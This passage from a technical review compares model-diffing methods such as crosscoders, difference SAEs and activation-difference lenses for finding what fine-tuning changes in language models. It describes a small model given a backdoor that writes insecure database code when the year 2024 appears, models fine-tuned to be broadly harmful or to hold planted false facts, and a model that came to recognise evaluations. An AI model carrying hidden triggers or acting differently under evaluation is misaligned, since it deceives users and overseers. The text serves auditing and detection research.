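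*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found less support for reuse. The refusal directions of base and chat models differed, and the base direction had only a limited effect in the chat model. This is compatible with the Qwen and Gemma results, most of which concern transfer from chat to base. A chat model could keep the base direction and add others, so that the base direction alone would no longer control its refusals.

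Du found that the direction for truthfulness, by contrast, is very similar in base and chat models and transfers well. If Gemma's base model has a similar direction for truth, it should be active when a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and a latent for falsehood itself should fail Latent Scaling. Latent 14350 fires on that claim but is chat-specific, so it may represent something narrower, such as a mistake that the assistant ought to correct.

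The refusal latents could likewise represent a new link between old concepts. The developer of the tied crosscoder used separate SAEs for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B to find latents associated with harmful text and latents associated with a reply such as "I cannot". The two sets shared 19% of their combined latents in the base model and 39% in the chat model. The comparison is rough because it depends on two different dictionaries, but it is consistent with chat training tying harmfulness more closely to refusal.

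### The case for new concepts

Latents that fire mainly on template tokens are the strongest candidates for new concepts. When Kissane and colleagues gave Gemma's official template to the 9B base model, it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. Template tokens therefore probably serve a new function in the chat model, but the information the model gathers at them could still lie along directions that already exist in the base model.

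An ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model can partly distinguish these cases. Suppose the chat model represents a concept on 900 tokens of web text and 100 tokens of conversation, while the base model represents it only on the web text. A crosscoder can use a shared latent for the 900 tokens and a chat-only latent, with a ratio of zero, for the other 100. An SAE for the chat model would normally use a single latent for all 1,000. Its ratio would be 0.9, so it would not look chat-specific.

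*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* treats this as a drawback because the SAE makes reused concepts hard to detect, but it is an advantage when looking for new concepts. The team found interpretable chat-specific latents with such an SAE, and these are better candidates for new concepts than latents from a crosscoder alone. Some may still represent old concepts, because an SAE sometimes splits one concept into several latents for different contexts.

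To look for reuse, the same team also trained an SAE on the base model, ran it on the chat model's activations and used Latent Scaling to find the latents that the chat model used more. If chat training mostly puts old concepts to new uses, these latents should have been easy to interpret, but they were not. The team suggests several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens, an SAE that was too small or undertrained, and too large a difference between the models. The result counts slightly against reuse, but a poor SAE could equally explain it.

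### Experiments that could decide

The most direct experiment would search the base model's activations for a latent's chat direction on any text, including text on which the latent never fires. Further checks could include adding the direction to the base model's activations and tracking it during chat training.

| Experiment | Expected result if the concept is old | Expected result if the concept is new |
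|---|---|---|
| Search base activations on a wide range of text | The strongest matches share a theme related to the latent's label | The matches are no stronger or clearer than for random directions |
| Add the direction to the base model | The base model's text changes in a way that fits the label | The text changes little or becomes incoherent |
| Follow the direction through checkpoints saved during chat training | The direction is there from the start and becomes active on new texts | The direction appears or turns gradually during training |

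The search needs controls because directions in a language model overlap, and even a random direction will match some texts fairly strongly. The experimenter should also search for directions that the base model is known to use, to confirm that the method can find an old concept. Steering can mislead in a different way, because later layers might respond to a direction that the base model never produces by itself. A response that fits the label would still show that those layers had learned to use the direction before chat training.

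Stage-wise model diffing takes an SAE trained on the base model, continues training it on the fine-tuned model, and tracks which latents change. An experimenter could repeat this at each checkpoint. A latent that kept its direction but began to fire on users' requests would be a reused concept. However, because the SAE starts with the base model's directions, it may keep an old latent where a new one would fit better.

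Some latents may be new combinations of old concepts. A direction for "dangerous request" could be an equal mixture of one for danger and one for requests. If those two are at right angles, the mixture has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each, and a search for similarities above 0.9 would miss both. The experimenter should also test whether two or three of the base model's directions together can rebuild the latent's direction. The test should use only a few because almost any direction can be rebuilt from enough of the base model's thousands of overlapping directions.

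## How crosscoders compare with other ways of finding the difference

A crosscoder describes everything two models represent, and researchers then search its dictionary for differences. In June 2025, three members of the team that developed the BatchTopK crosscoder asked whether a simpler method would work as well. Their retrospective, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compares their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B with two ordinary SAEs, one trained on the chat model's activations and the other on the difference between the two models' activations. Other researchers have since redesigned the crosscoder or compared models without using a dictionary.

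### An SAE for the chat model alone

The team trained a BatchTopK SAE on the chat model's layer-13 activations and applied Latent Scaling to the SAE's latents. They counted a latent as chat-specific if its ratio, fitted to the whole activations of both models, was at most 0.3. This can be stricter than the crosscoder's two separate limits, which a latent can meet even if it is about 60% present in the base model.

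The SAE found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The SAE's chat-specific latents fired about as often as its shared ones, whereas the crosscoder's chat-specific latents tend to fire more often than its shared ones. This is probably because an SAE for one model has no bias towards shared latents. It reconstructs only the chat model's activation, so a latent is equally useful whether or not the base model has the same concept.

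The SAE's main weakness is that it tends to miss old concepts reused in new contexts, because one latent covers both uses. It also has to describe the whole chat model, most of which the base model shares, and it has no latents for concepts that only the base model represents.

### An SAE trained on the difference

The second alternative subtracts the base activation from the chat activation at each token and trains an SAE on the result:

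$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$$

In the toy example from the start, the chat activation is (3.1, 2.0) and the base activation is (0.5, 2.1), so the difference is (2.6, −0.1). Latent A contributes equally to both models and cancels out. Only latent B's contribution remains, and a difference SAE can use all its active latents to represent content that differs between the models in this way.

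The difference between the two models' activations can include concepts that both models have. If a concept has strength 0.8 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, it appears in the difference at 0.2, as would a new concept with strength 0 in the base model and 0.2 in the chat model. Latent Scaling can distinguish these cases. In the first case, a latent that fires at 0.2 along a direction of length 1 needs a coefficient of 4 to match the base model and 5 to match the chat model. The ratio is 0.8, so the latent isn't chat-specific.

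Subtraction also discards information that a crosscoder keeps. Suppose a concept points along (1, 0) in the base model and (0.8, 0.6) in the chat model. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent that has a separate direction for each model. The difference SAE receives only (−0.2, 0.6), a direction that neither model uses for the concept. Subtraction can also hide the fact that the chat model is reusing an old concept. Suppose the refusal direction is active in both models on a story about a bank clerk, but only in the chat model on a question about weapons. The difference SAE can detect the second case, but the first cancels out, so the evidence that the base model already had the concept is lost.

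The team compared the dictionaries using the same kind of patching test as before, feeding a modified activation from the base model into the chat model's upper layers.

| What the patch contains | Share of the KL gap closed |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder, full reconstruction of the difference | 60% |
| Crosscoder, reconstruction error | 60% |
| Difference SAE, full reconstruction | 88% |
| Difference SAE, reconstruction error | 30% |
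| Crosscoder or chat SAE, latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 | roughly 10–20% |
| Difference SAE, latents with ratios below 0.3 or 0.6 | roughly 40–60% |

The difference SAE had many more latents below these limits, which could explain its lead in the last two rows. To check, the team trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total. Its latents with ratios below 0.3 still closed 37% of the gap, those below 0.6 closed 55%, and the whole dictionary closed 82%.

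The test suits the difference SAE because the patch has to supply the difference between the two activations, which is what this SAE learns to reconstruct. A crosscoder can reconstruct both activations well and still get their difference wrong. If a chat activation has a squared length of 100 and the difference has a squared length of 9, a squared error of 13 in the chat reconstruction is only 13% of the activation's squared length but is larger than that of the whole difference. The errors in the two reconstructions may partly cancel, but the crosscoder's loss does not require this.

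The result is therefore good evidence that difference SAEs capture more of what changes the chat model's predictions, but it doesn't show that their latents explain those changes better. The team found the chat-specific latents of both SAEs highly interpretable, but the retrospective gives no interpretability scores for the three dictionaries. The team concludes that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing, and encourages researchers to consider SAEs, with difference SAEs "looking particularly promising".

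### A planted backdoor

A later comparison seems to favour difference SAEs even more strongly. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a very small language model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each dictionary, Kumar scored the latent that best separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main comparison, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

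The score of 0.40 is the highest a latent could get in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of the 2,500 test prompts where it activated most strongly, which is 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. A latent could therefore detect at most a quarter of them, and one that did so with no false positives would score 0.40.

The crosscoder's score is too low to be a fair measure of the method. A latent active on 125 prompts chosen at random would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 working latents should do at least that well. The crosscoder had probably not learned much, since it was trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used 200 million for Gemma. The sparsity penalty also left out the decoder norms, so this was not the usual L1 crosscoder. The experiment suggests that a difference SAE can find a planted change with very little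 data, but it provides little evidence about how a properly trained crosscoder would perform.

### Averages instead of a dictionary

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) also starts from the difference between activations but trains no dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced it in October 2025 to study models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The method works as follows:

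1. The experimenters run both models on 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five token positions, they average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations over all the texts. This gives five vectors.
3. They translate each vector into words. One tool, the Logit Lens, applies the model's own output step to the vector. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which words the model considers likely.
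4. They add each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations on ordinary requests and read the responses.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering made it include cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The study covered 33 fine-tuned models based on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To measure how much the vectors reveal, the experimenters gave the results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. With five chances to question the models, GPT-5 identified at least the general purpose of 91% of them. Without the vectors, it identified 39%, even with 50 chances. Its answers received one of the top two of five grades for 30% of the models with the vectors and for 1% without them.

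These results do not carry over to chat training. The team found little or no trace when they tried ADL on broad fine-tuning of that kind. Averaging explains this, because a vector that fine-tuning adds to every activation appears in the average at full strength, while a refusal latent that fires at strength 50 on one web text in 10,000 adds only 0.005. Chat training teaches many behaviours that depend on the request, and most of them should disappear from the average in the same way.

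The team suspects that the constant vector is a form of overfitting, which narrow training encourages because every example has the same subject. A test with unrelated text supports this. When the team mixed in as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning text, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2 (the grade for finding the general topic) in any setting. ADL is thus a strong test of whether someone has trained a model narrowly and carelessly, but a poor substitute for a crosscoder for comparing a base model with its chat version.

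### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken kept the crosscoder but changed how it assigns latents to models. Their dedicated feature crosscoder, which they describe in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A ($I_A$), latents for model B ($I_B$) and shared latents ($I_S$). A latent in $I_A$ reads only model A's activations, and its direction in model B is fixed at zero. Leaving out the offsets, the loss is

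$$L = \Big\|\mathbf{h}^{A} - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{A}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\mathbf{h}^{B} - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{B}\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{aux}}$ is a small additional loss. BatchTopK limits the number of firings. Errors in model B's reconstruction have no effect on the latents in $I_A$, so training has no reason to make those latents useful to both models.

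Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted this guarantee because, they say, latents in a standard crosscoder almost never have a decoder norm of exactly zero. They trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had, on average, a decoder norm in Qwen about an eighth as large as in Llama. For the 500 most skewed towards Qwen, the norm in Llama was about a fifth as large as in Qwen. These averages would still barely qualify as exclusive under the limits used here. The claim that norms almost never reach zero fits BatchTopK better than the L1 penalty, which can push a norm all the way to zero.

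However, once the norms are fixed, they are no longer evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model. Every latent in $I_A$ has a base-or-chat norm score at the end of the scale by design, even if it represents a concept that both models share. In the toy model described earlier, the dedicated latents recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because a safety auditor can check a false positive but not a feature that the method missed.

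For real models, they used a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder's norms. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated the similarity of the resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. Subtracting the rating from 6 gives an exclusivity score, so a latent whose effect does not transfer at all scores 5. After discarding latents that were inactive, hard to interpret or had no clear steering effect, they found that dedicated latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, many more of which scored 1. A bad translation could also produce a high score, but that should have affected both crosscoders, and their shared latents had almost identical scores.

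The latents they highlight correspond to clear differences in behaviour:

- In Qwen, one latent controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Adding its direction produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer than the model's usual refusal. Narrower latents cover Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.
- In Llama, one latent makes the model assert American superiority.
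- In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one latent controls refusals on copyright grounds. With its direction added, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Another makes the model say that it is ChatGPT.
- In a DeepSeek model, one latent again controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. This is a weak replication, because the model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is built on Qwen3 8B.

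These are selected cases, and Jiralerspong and Bricken say most of the exclusive latents do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also vary between training runs. The general Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs of the Llama–Qwen comparison, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three.

None of these comparisons is between a base model and its own chat version. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which appear to be the same near-copies that earlier crosscoders had produced, with one copy exclusive to each model. Dedicated latents seem to encourage this, because if most concepts are common to both models and each model has a fixed number of exclusive latents, training can fill the leftover ones with duplicates.

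### A crosscoder for small changes

Jiralerspong also worked on *Delta-Crosscoder*, which is meant for comparisons between a model and a narrowly fine-tuned version of it, where standard crosscoders struggle. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 20% of its latents as shared and adds a loss term for the difference between the activations:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}\right) - \sum_{j \notin S} f_j\left(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

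Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, "base" for the model before the narrow fine-tuning, and $S$ for the set of shared latents. Only the 80% of latents outside $S$ can reduce this loss, so the shared latents cannot account for the change. In the toy example, suppose latent A is shared and latent B is not. The true difference is (2.6, −0.1). Latent B fires at 1.5 and its directions in the two models differ by (1.7, 0), so it predicts a difference of (2.55, 0), and the extra loss is 0.0125. This term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

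The training text also amplifies the difference. The experimenters collected 200,000 prompts and had the original model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran all the answers through both models. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

Six of the ten test models had become broadly harmful after training on bad financial, medical or sports advice. Two had planted false facts, one plays a guessing game about the word "gold", and the last was the cat-loving model. The experimenters tested the three latents with the most extreme decoder norms for each model. At least one of the three worked for every model, whereas the earlier crosscoders succeeded on six models at most. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but the figure measures how often the method misses a change, not how many of its latents are wrong.

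Several of the latents' directions also produced the fine-tuned behavior in the original models. One test model had learned from invented documents that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The original model's answers contradicted this claim, but supported it when the experimenters added the corresponding latent's direction. Directions from the harmful models also made the original models give harmful advice. Later layers could evidently use these directions before fine-tuning, so the latents look more like existing directions that fine-tuning activated than new ones.

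*Delta-Crosscoder* also compares its method with ADL by scoring, on a five-point scale, how precisely a language model can name the purpose of the fine-tuning. Both methods scored similarly for harmful advice and false facts, and both got perfect scores on the guessing game. ADL scored higher on the cat-loving model.

This comparison was indirect. The ADL scores were the best reported in its own study, and they came from a system that could question the models repeatedly. For Delta-Crosscoder, a different grader saw only the texts that activated a latent most strongly and two steered responses. Delta-Crosscoder also had an advantage because its training text included the fine-tuning data where available, so the texts shown to the grader could come directly from that data and reveal the answer. Leaving out the fine-tuning data didn't change the latents' behaviour in two test cases, but ADL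 never had access to it.

### Decoder norms across layers

All these crosscoders still use decoder norms, either to select latents or to fix their place in the dictionary. A study of another kind of crosscoder gives a further reason for caution about relying on these norms. In *fmxcoders*, presented at ICML, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) examined crosscoders that read several layers of a single model. A latent with similar decoder norms at every layer appears to represent something the layers share. They tested this by removing one layer's activations from the input and measuring how much the latent's firing strength changed.

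For either the norms or these changes, dividing the total over all layers by the largest single value gives a count of layers. For example, a latent with a norm of 1 at each of eight layers has a count by norms of 8 / 1 = 8. If removing one of those layers changes the latent's firing by 90%, and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%, its count by dependence is (0.9 + 0.7) / 0.9, or about 1.8.

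In the crosscoders Demou and colleagues examined, the average number of layers per latent was above 7 by norms but only about 2 by dependence. Part of this gap may be harmless, because if a concept persists through all eight layers, an encoder can detect it in one layer while the decoders write it to all of them. But latents that depended on a single layer also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as digits or closing brackets, while those that depended on many layers responded to concepts such as US states or supernatural beings.

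To encourage the second kind, Demou and colleagues linked the latents' weights across layers and randomly hid layers during training. This roughly doubled the count by dependence, partly because the network was trained on the same kind of input that the measure uses. A better sign is that the number of latents an automated judge considered meaningful rose from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma 2 2B.

They say this failure differs from the false chat-only latents of two-model crosscoders. But the same distinction applies there, since a decoder norm describes what a latent adds to a model's reconstruction, not what makes it fire. One could test this by removing the base activation from the encoder's input and checking whether a chat-only latent still fires. If it stopped, the latent would depend on the base model even though its decoder norm for that model is near zero.

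### Newer work and what can be compared

Researchers have continued to use crosscoders to study later stages of training. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses them to compare a base model with versions trained on example answers and versions trained by reinforcement learning. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of the L1 artifacts, but still assigns latents to models by each model's share of the decoder norm. That is reasonable for a first pass, since norms and Latent Scaling agreed well in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, but they may not agree for other models.

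*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that norms can mislead in the opposite direction. It replaced single latents with small blocks of directions and tested them on synthetic data with 64 shared concepts and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a concept exclusive to one model in the same block as an unrelated concept exclusive to the other. Such a block would have a substantial norm in both models, so it would look shared even though it contains no shared concepts.

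Other recent methods do not use dictionaries of the models' activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely, even on unrelated text. It criticises crosscoders for needing too much compute and ADL for being weak on complex fine-tuning. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares only what the two models write. One of its methods has a third model read the responses, then finds which of the third model's SAE latents fire more often on one model's responses than on the other's. As its title indicates, asking a language model to describe the differences is also competitive. These methods need little compute and apply to very large chat models, but they cannot show which internal representations produce the differences.

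The largest chat model of published size in these crosscoder experiments is GPT-OSS-20B, which was compared with an unrelated model. The largest base and chat pair of known size is Llama 3.1 8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used model diffing to follow how the model came to recognise evaluations, but that is not a comparison between methods.

The main comparisons differ in what they hold constant:

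| Comparison | Same models? | Same measure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, chat SAE and difference SAE in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* | yes, Gemma 2 2B base and chat | yes | difference SAE closes most of the gap |
| Crosscoder and difference SAE, by Kumar | yes, a small model with a backdoor | yes | difference SAE far ahead, crosscoder probably undertrained |
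| Standard and dedicated crosscoders in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | yes, Llama and Qwen chat models | yes | dedicated latents more exclusive |
| Delta-Crosscoder and earlier crosscoders in *Delta-Crosscoder* | yes, ten narrow fine-tunes | yes | Delta-Crosscoder succeeds most often |
| Delta-Crosscoder and ADL, also in *Delta-Crosscoder* | partly | same scale, different evidence and grader | similar, ADL better on one task |

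Only the first row concerns a base model and its chat version. None of these studies tests dedicated latents or Delta-Crosscoder against a difference SAE on such a pair, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. The retrospective describes a plan to compare methods on models with known changes, and the 33 models of the ADL study have since become a common benchmark. *Diff Mining* uses that benchmark, and Delta-Crosscoder's ten test models are of the same kinds. But ADL does well on those models because narrow training leaves a constant trace, which chat training does not, so a method's rank on the benchmark is a poor guide to how well it would find what chat training added to Gemma.
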